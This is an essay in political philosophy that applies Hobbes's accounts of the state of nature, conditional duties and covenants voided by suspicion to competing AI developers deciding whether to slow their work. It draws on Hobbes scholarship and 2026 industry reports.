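# Hobbes on conditional obligation and reasonable suspicion, applied to competing AI developers

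## Hobbes's terms and the developers' problem

A company that trains advanced AI models might be willing to delay a release, or to spend more on safeguards, if its competitors did the same, but it doubts that they will. The question is whether this doubt entitles it to carry on as before. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) gave a general answer. He held that reason always requires people to want peace with one another, but requires them to act peaceably only when they can do so safely. An agreement that nobody can enforce therefore lapses once one side has good grounds to suspect that the other will not keep it. He also held that once one side has kept its part of a bargain, the other must do the same.

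Hobbes set out his political theory three times, in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), *De Cive* (1642 in Latin, 1651 in English) and *Leviathan* (1651). In the preface to *De Cive* (*The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*, vol. 2), he explains that he had planned to write first about matter and human nature. He says he brought the political part forward because people in England, a few years before the civil war, were quarrelling so fiercely over rulers' rights and subjects' obedience.

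At the end of 2026 the frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest current capability, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* recounts that the heads of all four spoke in favour of a slower pace that September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it took the four biggest labs nine hours to do so. Developers could show restraint by slowing the work that makes models more capable, keeping a finished model or some of its abilities from the public, or paying for safeguards and outside checks. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's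 chief executive, asks companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let resident outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He does not ask anyone to stop training models.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that any of these companies could in theory slow down, but lists the obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and every country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole field.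 Hobbes described a similar problem among people without a government, who may each want a quieter life and still have reason not to be the first to try it.

### Why peaceable people strike first

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* Hobbes names three principal causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain. Glory makes them attack for reputation, even over a smile or a difference of opinion that they take as a slight. Diffidence, by which he means distrust, makes them attack for safety. All three appear in reports about the AI industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for stock market listings of possibly record size. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that the industry needed to put aside egos as well as competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives distrust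 as a reason for having entered the field, arguing that refraining from building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Hobbes's argument depends mostly on distrust, because distrust gives even people who care for neither gain nor glory a reason to attack. He holds that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody can rely on strength alone. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must therefore expect that others may band together to take it. The most reasonable protection is what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means mastering other people, by force or by trickery, until nobody is left who is strong enough to be a danger. Even those who would gladly stay within modest bounds have to do this, because some people enjoy conquest and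 carry it further than their safety requires, and the moderate cannot hold out for long by defence alone while the conquerors grow stronger.

Hobbes writes in the preface to *De Cive* that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, we cannot tell them apart, so even the most honest people must suspect others and forestall them. In a note to the first chapter, he defines fear as a certain foresight of future evil, not just panic. It includes distrust and precaution, as when people lock their doors at night, travellers carry swords, and kingdoms fortify their frontiers. He thinks everyone in the state of nature has a will to hurt, but he blames those who have it from vanity more than those who have it because they need to defend themselves against the vain.

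Hobbes's examples of precaution show where his argument is most open to challenge, because a person can lock a door out of fear without injuring anybody. To get from "I cannot tell who is dangerous" to "I must strike first", he also has to claim that defence will fail, and he bases that claim on the conquerors' growing power. For a developer, the equivalent of striking first is building the more capable model before a rival does. Hobbes's reasoning about human beings cannot by itself settle whether anything less would protect the developer, because that is a question of fact.

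Kinch Hoekstra, a historian of political thought, adds in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind* (2007) that the three motives are worse in combination, because timid people who live among seekers of gain and glory have more to fear and so will strike sooner. He thinks it may be too simple to say that people without a government face a prisoner's dilemma, as a popular game theory reading of the argument does. In that dilemma, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. But people who expect to meet again can begin by cooperating and then answer like with like, and if that worked they could have peace without a sovereign. Hoekstra replies on Hobbes's behalf that such habits grow only where the first encounters carry little risk and further ones are likely, and that neither condition holds where the first mistake may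 be fatal.

A developer that would hold back if its rivals did is in what game theorists call an assurance game. It likes mutual restraint best and fears being the only one to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, it would race even against a restrained rival. In an assurance game, doubt about the other side is enough to cause the race, and good evidence about the other side might be enough to end it. Much then depends on how much a developer would lose by misjudging its rivals. Amodei, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, defends an international speed limit on self-improving AI on the ground that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. If he is right, a first step towards restraint is much less dangerous than a first step towards peace in Hobbes's picture, and Hoekstra's reply is somewhat weaker here.

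Hobbes calls the resulting condition war, even when nobody is fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War, likewise, is a known disposition to fight, and it lasts as long as there is no assurance to the contrary. His earlier definitions, in the *Elements* and *De Cive*, cover only the time in which people declare their will to fight by words or deeds. *Leviathan* adds the clause about assurance, so peace now requires evidence.

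### Right, law and common power

In Hobbes, the state of nature is the condition of people with no common power over them. People are in it whenever they lack a commonwealth, whether they have not yet set one up or a civil war has destroyed it, and sovereigns are always in it towards one another. Hoekstra stresses that it is not a primitive age. Whether companies that live under national laws can be in it is disputed. A common power is an authority with both the right and the force to compel all parties to perform. A regulator with a statute but no means of enforcing it has only the right, and a gang leader has only the force. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Requiring them to do so presupposes something like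 Hobbes's common power, and without one, whether they hold a model back depends on their willingness alone.

In that condition everyone has the right of nature: the liberty to do whatever he judges necessary to preserve his own life. Hobbes argues separately in the *Elements* that each person must be the judge of his own danger. If it were against reason for me to judge mine, someone else would have to judge it. But whatever entitles him to judge what concerns me equally entitles me to judge what concerns him, including his verdict about me, so the decision comes back to my own judgement. This argument assumes that the two of us are equals and that no third party stands above us. The right covers honest mistakes about danger, but Hobbes says in a note to *De Cive* that a man who claims something is necessary for his preservation without believing it may be breaking the law of nature.

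For Hobbes, a law of nature is a rule found by reason that forbids people to destroy their own lives and directs them to seek peace. A right is a liberty to act or not, while a law is an obligation to do one or the other. The first law tells everyone to pursue peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it, and to use the means of war where there is none. The second tells each person to give up his right to all things and to be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. It applies only "when others are so too", meaning equally willing. Hobbes writes that someone who disarmed alone would expose himself as prey, which nobody has a duty to do.

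### Contract, covenant and bare promise

People give up rights mostly by exchanging them, and a contract is any such mutual transfer. A customer who hands over coins and takes a loaf of bread makes and completes a contract at once, so neither side has to trust the other.

A covenant is a contract in which at least one party is trusted to perform later. Suppose a decorator paints a kitchen on Friday and the owner has agreed to pay on Monday. The decorator is the first performer, the party who carries out its side before the other, and the owner, who still owes his side, is the second performer. In other covenants both sides perform later, as when two shopkeepers in the same street agree that from next month neither will open on Sundays. If one starts before the other, he loses a day's trade and has only the other's word that he will close too. The first performer bears the risk, because the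 second already has what he wanted and is tempted to keep it for nothing. Hobbes writes in the *Elements* that where nothing can compel the second performer, the first merely betrays himself to the other's greed.

A bare promise is different from both. If an uncle tells his niece that he will give her his car next summer, and she gives and promises nothing in return, Hobbes holds that his words transfer no right to the car. "I will give" shows that he has not given it yet, and until he does, he is still deliberating and may change his mind. If he had said that he gives her the car now, to collect next summer, she would have gained the right to it at once.

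However, the future tense alone does not settle whether a promise binds. In *Leviathan*, a promise made in exchange for a benefit is a binding covenant, because the other party would not have performed first without it. Silence, an action or refraining from an action may also show that someone has agreed to a contract. But a contract requires an exchange. If one side gives something up merely in the hope that the other will respond with friendship or service, Hobbes calls it a free gift, and a recipient who does nothing in return is guilty of ingratitude but not of injustice.

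In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic "unilaterally" to admit resident evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company appears to have made its commitment conditional on the other's, so Hobbes would class both as bare promises until the companies act on them. A developer that held back a model in the hope that others would follow would be making a gift, and rivals could take advantage of it without breaking any covenant. Altman also hinted at a pact among companies. If each company agreed to hold back in return for the others doing so, the pact would be a covenant that no party had yet performed, like the shopkeepers', and Hobbes thought suspicion could undo covenants of this kind.

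### The argument in six steps

Put together, and applied to AI developers, the argument runs as follows.

1. The laws of nature always require people to desire peace and sincerely to try for it, but they require peaceable action only from those who have sufficient security, that is, enough assurance that others will comply.
2. Where there is no common power, a covenant that both sides have still to perform is void once something new gives either of them a reasonable suspicion that the other will not perform.
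3. Once one side has performed, it is against reason for the other to break faith, even if breaking faith seems to pay; this is Hobbes's answer to an imagined opponent whom he calls the Foole.
4. Frontier developers have no common power over them that could compel restraint.
5. What each developer knows of its rivals gives it reasonable suspicion that they will not hold back.
6. Therefore, unless a rival has already performed its side of a covenant with it, a developer has no duty of restraint for as long as that suspicion remains reasonable.

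The first three steps come from Hobbes. The fourth and fifth are claims about companies, laws and evidence in 2026, and someone could deny them while accepting all of *Leviathan*. The sixth also assumes that any duty of restraint a developer has comes from the laws of nature or a covenant with its rivals, rather than, for instance, a statute or a promise to its customers.

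## What the laws of nature require when others do not comply

The first step of the argument comes from a passage near the end of chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes explains when the laws of nature bind. They always bind *in foro interno* ("in the inner court"), which means that people must want the laws to take effect. They do "not always" bind *in foro externo*, in the outer court of action. Because Hobbes writes "not always" rather than "never", people may have to act on some of the laws even where there is no government.

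To explain the exemption, Hobbes imagines someone who is modest, easy to deal with, and keeps every promise at a time and place where nobody else does. This person would "make himself a prey to others" and ensure his own ruin. Since every law of nature aims to preserve people, none can require that. The exemption therefore rests on the same purpose as the laws, and applies only where obeying them would defeat that purpose. In Hobbes's example, nobody else complies, and complying leads to ruin. A developer that would lose a few months' sales by waiting, or that has some rivals who are also waiting, is in a different position. To claim the exemption, it would have to show that holding back endangers it.

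Hobbes then considers someone who has sufficient security that others will observe the laws towards him but does not observe them himself. In Hobbes's view, that person is seeking war, and with it his own violent destruction. He can no longer use fear as an excuse. Sufficient security does not require certainty, and it concerns only how others will behave towards him, so he cannot demand proof that they treat everybody well before he observes the laws.

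Many real cases fall between these two, because some rivals comply and the assurance is partial. The passage does not settle these cases, and how much suspicion makes compliance unsafe is a separate question. In chapter 17, Hobbes adds that a person has kept the laws of nature if he is willing to keep them whenever he safely can. Someone who arms himself because he is in real danger, and who would willingly disarm if the danger passed, has therefore not broken these laws. Hobbes extends this to people whose government is too weak to protect them, who may also lawfully rely on their own strength.

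The second law of nature is conditional only on others being equally willing to give up their rights, whereas the duty to act on the laws depends on security that others will in fact keep them. When the heads of the four developers endorsed a slower pace in September, they gave one another some evidence of willingness but very little security. On Hobbes's terms, this would require each of them to be ready to accept limits that the others accepted too, but not yet to hold back a model.

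### *De Cive* and the laws that bind even in war

Hobbes had already drawn the distinction in *De Cive* (chapter 3, article 27), where he says that most people acknowledge the laws of nature but fail to keep them because of "their perverse desire of present profit". He adds that if a few humbler people kept these laws while others did not, they would not be following reason and would only be destroyed sooner. Here Hobbes traces the problem to greed and excuses the people who have to live among the greedy. A developer that appeals to the exemption because its rivals are chasing profit cannot use it to justify chasing profit itself.

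Meanwhile, everyone must keep "a readiness of mind" to observe the laws as soon as doing so seems likely to serve the laws' purpose. Hobbes concludes that the law of nature binds always and everywhere in conscience, but in outward action only when people can safely follow it. He also writes that nobody has to practise *all* these laws among people who do not practise them, and he explains this wording in a note.

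According to the note, a person who sets aside some of the laws for the sake of peace or self-preservation fulfils the law of nature more than he breaks it. Someone who "plunders plunderers" acts equitably, and generous behaviour that would be honourable in peacetime can be self-betrayal in war. But Hobbes holds that people must keep certain laws even in war, such as those against drunkenness and cruelty, which he defines as revenge without regard to any future good. He cannot see how drunkenness or cruelty could bring peace nearer or help to preserve anybody. Other people's misconduct therefore excuses a breach only if the breach could protect someone.

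Hobbes objects to drunkenness because people need their reason to work out what the laws of nature require, and he sees no difference between failing to do one's duty and deliberately making oneself unable to do it. A developer would be doing something similar if, to avoid finding out whether its rivals had slowed down, it closed the team responsible for checking, and it could not defend the closure by pointing to the rivals.

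In the English text of 1651, Hobbes ends the note by saying that people have a right to do what they do from necessity, for peace or to preserve themselves, and that "otherwise every damage done to a man would be a breach" of natural law. This could mean only that all harm would be wrong if people had no such right, or it could mean that all harm done for any other purpose *is* wrong. The philosopher S. A. Lloyd (2021), in *Interpreting Hobbes's Moral Theory*, quotes a translation with the second meaning, in which any harm violates natural law unless one of the three excuses applies. If that reading is right, anyone who does harm must be able to justify it, even in the state of nature.

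### What the inner duty asks for

In both books, Hobbes says the laws of nature are easy to keep because they require only that people endeavour to keep them. But in *Leviathan* he specifies "an unfeigned and constant endeavour", so people can fail either by pretending or by giving up when the effort becomes inconvenient. In *De Cive* he says the person who succeeds tries with his whole might to make his *actions* fit the laws, which takes more than wishing the world were different.

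Since the duty concerns the will, a person can also break it while doing the right thing. Hobbes says that someone who acts in agreement with the law while believing he is acting against it has still broken it, because his purpose was against the law. Suppose a company gives a rival its safety tests, believing they contain a flaw that will lead the rival into an accident. If the tests are in fact sound and the rival's models become safer, the company has still broken the law of nature, even though a peaceable company would also have shared the tests.

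In *De Cive* Hobbes applies this to motives. A man who does everything the law commands, but only because he fears punishment or wants to look good, is unjust. Hobbes also allows that a just man may do many unjust things through weakness. A developer that delays a model only to win admiring headlines has therefore done a just act without being just, and outsiders will need to look at more than the delay to judge whether the developer is sincere.

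### Laws that people can usually keep in safety

The laws against cruelty and drunkenness are the only examples in the note, but several other laws pass the same test because breaking them would seldom protect anybody.

The law of pardon is the clearest case. It requires people to forgive past offences when the offender repents, asks for pardon and gives "caution" (a guarantee) for the future. Hobbes says that peace granted to someone who remains hostile is only fear, and no law requires it. Because the law does not apply until there is a guarantee, a person who has received one can hardly claim that forgiving is too dangerous. A developer could not refuse for ever to deal with a rival that broke a promise last year but has since opened its records and accepted checks.

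Under another law, people who agree to give up some of their rights for the sake of peace may not keep any right that they would not be content for all the others to keep. Hobbes calls those who break this law arrogant. Obeying it does not weaken anyone's defences, because it governs only what a person may demand in a settlement that will bind the others too. A developer would break it by proposing a limit on large training runs that exempted its own.

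Mediators must have safe conduct, because anyone who has to seek peace has to allow the means of reaching it. Among companies, this might mean not punishing an employee who carries proposals to a competitor with both sides' permission, and not using the talks to hire away the other side's staff. Hobbes's laws also forbid showing hatred or contempt by word or gesture, since most people would sooner risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. A company loses nothing by following this law and not calling a rival stupid.

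Submitting disputes to an arbitrator is somewhat riskier, because a party that accepts a ruling may find that its opponent ignores it. Hobbes expects people to disagree about what somebody did and whether he was allowed to do it, and he thinks they remain as far from peace as ever unless they agree to abide by a third person's judgement. Nobody may judge his own case, and an arbitrator should not stand to gain more from one side's victory than from the other's. Even alone, a developer can safely declare itself ready for arbitration and name people it would accept, provided that they do not own shares in it.

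### Three accounts of the duty

Scholars agree that Hobbes thought people still have some duty when their neighbours do not comply with the laws of nature, but they disagree about what kind of duty it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, his moral theory is too ambiguous to have produced any consensus, and the disagreements stem from different views of what the laws of nature are.

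Some interpreters take the laws of nature to be rules of prudence, which tell people how to look after their own long-term interests. Alex Worsnip, in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, counts David Gauthier and Gregory Kavka among them, and Lloyd adds Jean Hampton. In the version that Worsnip attributes to Gauthier and Kavka, a person should follow the rules that would serve her best if *she* followed them over time, rather than those that would serve her best if *everyone* did. "Hold back dangerous models" might be an excellent rule for a developer if every company kept it, and a disastrous one if the developer kept it alone. A prudent developer has to judge the rule by what its rivals will do, so if they race, it has no remaining duty to hold back, only its own interest in ending the race.

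Hobbes gives this reading some support when he says that people call these rules laws "improperly", because they are theorems about what helps people preserve themselves. But on this reading, prudence would still forbid a developer to join a race if joining made disaster more likely for the developer itself than staying out, whatever its rivals did.

In *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* (1938), A. E. Taylor argued that this confuses the question of why I ought to keep the law with the question of what could induce me to keep it if knowing my duty is not enough. Self-interest answers only the second question. Taylor pointed out that Hobbes calls the laws of nature dictates and never advice. Hobbes also distinguishes counsel, which we follow because of its merits, from a command, which we obey because of who gave it. On Taylor's view, the duty exists before any government does. When Hobbes says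 that it does not always bind outward action, he means only that the duty is reciprocal, and that without a common power each person has to judge for himself whether the other side also wants peace.

Howard Warrender later developed a similar view, in which security is a *validating condition*, meaning one that must hold before an existing duty requires anyone to act. A doctor on call has a duty all night but has to act only if the telephone rings. A developer in an unsafe race would likewise have a standing duty of restraint, and would have to act on it as soon as it was safe to do so, without waiting for anyone to persuade it again.

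The difficulty is that commands need someone to issue them, and Taylor and Warrender both thought this was God. Lloyd quotes Warrender as saying that the binding force of the laws of nature depends on our regarding them as divine commands. Taylor admitted that he could not see how God's irresistible power, to which Hobbes appeals, could by itself create a moral obligation. He also noticed that on one version of the theory the laws would not be laws for atheists. Anyone who wants to keep the standing duty without the theology has to find another source for it.

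Lloyd takes the whole of Hobbes's moral theory to rest on reciprocity, the rule that we may not do to others what we would blame them for doing to us. The particular laws, such as those about pardon and arbitration, follow from this rule, which binds even people who have never made a covenant. If I keep the particular laws among people who will not, they can exploit me. I would object if anybody blamed me for resisting that, so I must allow everyone else to resist it too. When others do not comply, reciprocity itself therefore exempts me from the particular laws. In Lloyd's view, people must still act on reciprocity everywhere and always.

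On this reading, unlike the others, a developer that races from fear must accept that its rivals may do so for the same reason, and it does wrong if it condemns them while excusing itself. Lloyd gives the example of adultery in the 3:16 AM interview *Decriminalising Hobbes*. If I condemn you for cheating on your spouse but would not condemn myself, I act immorally, whereas if I condemn neither of us, I do nothing wrong when I cheat. Never having criticised anyone would still not excuse a developer on Lloyd's account, because everybody who has any aims wants the conditions in which people can pursue them. Universal war destroys those conditions, so nobody can sincerely say that he would not mind if others refused to seek peace.

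She also argues against the prudence reading. One person's misconduct will not plunge a society into war, she writes, because any given individual is "just not that important", so self-preservation cannot be what obliges people to behave well. The argument works well for a nation of millions but is much weaker for frontier developers, because there are so few of them. If one of four companies stopped complying, the other three might well follow. Prudence and reciprocity would then support much the same conduct.

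Worsnip rejects all three accounts. He holds that genuine obligations come only from covenants, which people make for selfish reasons but must then keep even against their own interests. In the state of nature, they have only reasons of self-interest. He relies on chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes says that right and wrong have no place without a common power, and on chapter 26, where Hobbes says that the laws of nature become actual laws only once there is a commonwealth. Even the rule against cruelty fits his account, since pointless cruelty harms a person's own chances of peace.

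Hobbes's wording favours the view that non-compliance by others suspends the duty to act rather than abolishing it. He asks for readiness "in the interim" and calls the laws immutable and eternal. He also says that a person who has security and does not keep the laws is seeking war, without adding that this person must first have made a new promise to keep them. Worsnip's passages show that Hobbes was reluctant to use the words "law" and "wrong" where nobody can enforce anything, but not that people in that condition may stop trying for peace. Why they must try remains uncertain, and there are passages in Hobbes that support each side.

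### A developer that races from fear

Suppose a developer has finished a model that its own testers want to examine for three more months. It expects two rivals to release similar models within weeks. It believes that if it waits, it will lose the customers and researchers it needs to stay at the frontier, and companies that care less about safety will dominate the field. So it releases the model now. Suppose also that its fear is reasonable and the danger serious enough for Hobbes's exemption to apply.

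We cannot tell from the release whether the developer is sincere, because a sincere company and an insincere one would both have gone ahead. We can judge better from its other conduct. The developer says that it would wait if its rivals had to, so it ought to welcome a rule that made them wait. Supporting a particular bill with penalties that would apply to itself is good evidence of sincerity. General praise for regulation is weaker evidence, since the company risks nothing by it when no bill is likely to pass. If the company calls for rules in speeches while its lobbyists oppose every proposal, or if it supports only a limit set just above the size of its own models, its endeavour looks feigned.

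A second test is whether the developer accepts inspection. It fears its rivals because it does not know what they are doing, and they have the same reason to fear it. By letting outsiders examine its models and plans, it offers its rivals the kind of assurance that it says it lacks. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit resident evaluators, which will count in their favour if the evaluators arrive and can see what matters. A company that wanted to inspect others while keeping its own work closed would be claiming a right that it denied to them.

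The strongest evidence that a developer's fear is sincere would be that it stopped racing once it had security, but this evidence comes late. The developer can give some of it earlier by stating what assurance it would need to stop, for instance that it will pause for three months if both rivals do so and an agreed auditor confirms it. Others can then hold it to its word. If it meets every offer with a new condition, its fear was probably an excuse.

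It also matters whether the developer does more than its fear requires. Hobbes says that someone who fights over things he does not need, but others do, is guilty of the war that follows. If the developer also dropped a safety check that would have taken one afternoon without delaying the release, its rivals' behaviour could not explain that decision.

None of these signs is conclusive. An honest company may oppose a badly drafted bill, and a company that is ahead may support a limit because it would keep its rivals behind. Hobbes would count support from that motive as a breach of the inner duty, even though the limit might do a great deal of good. To someone deciding whether to enact the limit, that good is likely to matter more than the company's motive.

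### Whether an inner duty is too cheap to matter

A critic may object that this requires very little, since any chief executive can say he wants a slower race and then carry on as before. Worsnip concludes that the inner duty is "not much like an 'obligation'" in the ordinary sense, partly because each person judges for himself when he is in danger and may stop observing the laws as soon as he thinks he is.

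The objection fails because Hobbes requires people to try to follow the laws of nature, not just to have a feeling. In many cases trying means outward acts that are already safe, such as offering equal terms, agreeing to arbitration or sparing a defeated rival pointless harm. A developer that refuses these cannot excuse itself by pointing to the race. The duty also limits the excuse. Unlike a company that claims a simple right to compete, a company that says it is racing only from fear has admitted that it must stop when there is nothing left to fear.

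The inner duty does almost nothing to prevent a race, though. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that the laws of nature go against our natural passions, and that we won't keep them unless some power makes us afraid to break them. If large numbers of people could keep them without such a power, he says, nobody would need a government. Developers cannot see one another's intentions, so a rival deciding whether to wait gains no security from a sincere wish it cannot verify.

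## When suspicion makes a covenant void

Developers that distrust one another could still sign an agreement to hold back. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains when an agreement of this kind fails. A covenant is void if it meets three conditions:

1. Neither party has performed its side yet, so each is trusting the other.
2. The parties are in the state of nature, with no common power over them.
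3. One of them has a reasonable suspicion that the other will not perform.

Suspicion can end the two shopkeepers' agreement to close on Sundays from next month only if there is no court to enforce it and neither shop has yet closed for a Sunday. If a town court would punish whichever of them opened, Hobbes thinks that neither could reasonably fear being the only one to close, so the one who has to close first must do so. If one of them has already closed for a Sunday, the other has benefited and owes something in return. Hobbes discusses this second case in his reply to the Foole.

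Hobbes's reason is that words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger unless people also fear some power that can punish them. He knows of two things that could strengthen a promise: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in appearing not to need to break it. He thinks people can rely only on fear, because such pride is too rare, "especially in the pursuers of wealth, command, or sensual pleasure", who make up most of mankind. Without a government, he says, all people can do is make each other swear by the God they fear. An oath adds nothing to the obligation, because a lawful covenant already binds in the sight of God.

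### Grounds that do not void a covenant

For Hobbes, though, the fear that voids a covenant must come from something that arose after the parties made it, "some new fact or other sign of the will not to perform". He argues that if something did not stop a person from promising, it should not stop him from performing. A shopkeeper who agreed to close on Sundays, knowing that Sunday was his neighbour's busiest day, cannot cite that a week later as a reason to open, because he accepted the risk when he agreed.

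In chapter 15, Hobbes applies the same reasoning to people's characters. Some writers thought that nobody had to keep faith with heretics, or with people who habitually broke their covenants with others. Hobbes replies that if a person's fault is enough to release us from a covenant, it should have been enough to stop us from making one. In *De Cive*, he adds that anyone who makes a contract he thinks he need not keep treats it as both pointless and not pointless. He concludes that we must either keep faith with everyone or refuse to bargain with the people we distrust. By this reasoning, a developer should raise a rival's record before signing, when it can still walk away or ask for inspections.

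A covenant also binds people who made it out of fear. Hobbes holds that if I promise a robber a hundred pounds the next day in return for my life, I owe him the money unless the civil law forbids me to pay. In the *Elements*, he argues that acting from fear is as voluntary as acting from greed, and that if fear voided covenants, no peace terms between enemies could have any force. A developer that joined a pause because it feared public anger or what its rivals' models might do could not withdraw on that ground. It could withdraw only if it feared that its rivals would not keep to the pause.

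### How the rule changed between 1640 and 1651

Hobbes's earliest version does not require a new cause. In the *Elements* (chapter 15, article 10), he says that covenants between people whom nobody can compel are "of none effect" when neither side has performed. He reasons that neither side has reason to go first if the other is unlikely to follow, and that the person who doubts is the judge of that likelihood. Under this version, the shopkeeper could have cited his neighbour's busy Sundays, provided he thought they made a breach likely.

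*De Cive* (chapter 2, article 11) is closer to *Leviathan*. The article's heading describes covenants in the state of nature as "in vain", but the text says that they are invalid if "a just suspicion" arises in either party. Hobbes still lets the doubting party judge whether the other is likely to perform. However, in a note on the word "arise", he says that a fear is just only if some new cause for it appears, either something done or some other sign of unwillingness to perform "from the other part".

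The text and the note can lead to different conclusions. If my partner was always likely to cheat me, it does not make sense for me to go first, so the covenant is void under the text. But I have no new cause of fear, so under the note it still binds me. The note ought to decide this case because it explains which suspicions count as just, and suspicion based on a risk that was always there does not.

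Over eleven years, Hobbes made these covenants harder to escape. In *Leviathan* he moves the requirement of a new cause into the main text and no longer asks directly whether performance is likely. He also leaves out the words "from the other part", an omission that will matter when the danger comes from an outsider.

Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, offers an explanation for part of this change. He thinks the early Hobbes believed that a person who truly wills a contract is physically bound to carry it out, as a stone is bound to fall. On that theory, the danger comes from people who only pretend to agree, and a contract made sincerely cannot later become void. By the time of *Leviathan*, Hobbes accepted that someone could mean a promise when he made it and break it afterwards. This would explain why he wanted evidence from after the covenant was made,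 although the note in *De Cive* shows that he already wanted it before *Leviathan*.

### Who decides whether a suspicion is reasonable

Hobbes requires the suspicion to be reasonable, but he also says that people in the state of nature are equal and "judges of the justness of their own fears". If the person who wants to withdraw also decides whether his fear is reasonable, the requirement may seem to add nothing.

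For Hobbes, someone can be the only judge of his own fear and still judge it badly. In a note on right reason in *De Cive*, he says that where there is no government, each person's own reason is the rule of his actions, which he does "at his own peril". People in that condition can tell right reasoning from false only by comparing it with their own. But Hobbes also says that right reasoning starts from true principles, and that people break the laws of nature by reasoning falsely about what they must do towards others to preserve themselves.

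Requiring a new cause makes bad judgement easier to detect, because a shopkeeper who withdraws has to point to something that arose after the agreement, and his neighbour can ask what it was and when it happened. The shopkeeper must also sincerely believe what he claims, but he alone decides how much the new fact proves.

According to the same note, each person uses his own reason to judge other people's reason in matters that concern him. The neighbour may therefore judge the shopkeeper's withdrawal unreasonable. He cannot fine the shopkeeper, but he can refuse to make another agreement with him. In an agreement among several companies, one company's withdrawal would also give the rest a new cause of fear, so a single bad judgement could end a covenant that everyone else was willing to keep.

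### Whether such covenants ever bind

Hobbes's explanation of the rule creates a harder problem. He says that words cannot restrain people without force, but everybody knows this before making a covenant, and he then says that what people knew beforehand cannot void it. Barry (1968), in *Warrender and His Critics*, notes that Hobbes voids the covenant on any reasonable suspicion and warns that whoever performs first betrays himself, but "a little later" requires a new cause. If the weakness of words is enough to justify suspicion, every covenant of this kind is void from the start; if not, these covenants are valid until something new appears.

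The case for holding covenants made in the natural condition void from the start comes mainly from chapter 15 of *Leviathan*. Hobbes says there that covenants of mutual trust are invalid where either side fears non-performance, and that nobody can remove the cause of this fear while people remain in the natural condition of war. He concludes that covenants become valid only when people set up a civil power strong enough to make them keep their word. In his answer to the Foole, he sets aside mutual promises where neither side has any security that the other will perform, "as when there is no civil power", because "such promises are no covenants".

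Kiesselbach takes the last remark to mean that these promises fall outside the definition of a covenant. But chapter 14 includes contracts that both sides are to perform later, and Hobbes calls such an agreement a covenant in the sentence that states the rule. The passage also gives little support to the idea that another kind of security, such as a large deposit that each party would lose by cheating, could take the place of a government, because Hobbes offers the lack of a civil power as an example of having no security.

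The wording of the rule favours the opposite reading, because a covenant that was void from the start could not become void upon suspicion. The requirement of a new cause would also never apply. Under a government, Hobbes thinks the fear is no longer reasonable, and without a government the covenant would already be void. He wrote one version of the argument without this requirement and added it later, so it is unlikely to be a slip.

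Some of Hobbes's examples support this reading, although the robber's victim does not, because the robber has already performed by letting him live. A better example is the weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear. Princes have no common power over them, and peace requires both to keep refraining from attack. Hobbes says the weaker prince must keep the peace unless "some new and just cause of fear" arises.

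In a similar case in *De Cive*, Hobbes imagines two realms with a contract that allows killing if one side has not performed by a certain day. He says that this presupposes another contract not to kill before then. If the day comes without performance, "the right of war returns", which implies that the second contract had suspended that right.

The origin of government raises a further difficulty for anyone who thinks these covenants are always void. People in the state of nature create a commonwealth by covenant, and if no covenant could bind them before they had a common power, it is hard to see how they could set up that power. Hobbes makes a related point in *De Cive*, where he says that if fear voided promises, it would void the promises that brought people into civil life. A defender could answer that this covenant is an exception because it creates the power that will enforce it. That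 answer would not apply to developers that merely promised one another to pause, since their promise would create no such power.

### Why a covenant would bind without force

According to Pomona College's *Obligation*, a set of class notes, Barry and the philosopher Aloysius Martinich agree that valid contractual obligations can exist in the state of nature, where there is no government. This does not settle the case of competing AI developers, because it would be true even if the only valid covenants were those in which one side had already performed.

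Kiesselbach explains that, for Martinich, the laws of nature bind people morally because they are God's word, and one of these laws requires people to perform their covenants. If security is a validating condition, as Warrender holds, the duty to keep a pause would exist from the day of signing, but a well-founded suspicion would suspend it.

Barry's account of obligation in *Leviathan* does not rely on divine commands. He holds that, by definition, people can come under an obligation only by giving up a right. On this view, a developer that gave up its right to start a training run would be obliged not to start it, with or without a court. One objection, from a class discussion recorded by Pomona College, is that Barry thinks the laws of nature do not themselves oblige anybody, yet the requirement to keep covenants is one of those laws.

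In a note, Barry takes the law about covenants to mean that when you have given up a right, it should stay given up. If people first had to give up the right to go back on their word, they would need a further promise to make that one hold, and so on without end. This shows that a second promise cannot explain why the first one binds, but it leaves open what does, so someone who asks why a right should stay given up will probably not be satisfied.

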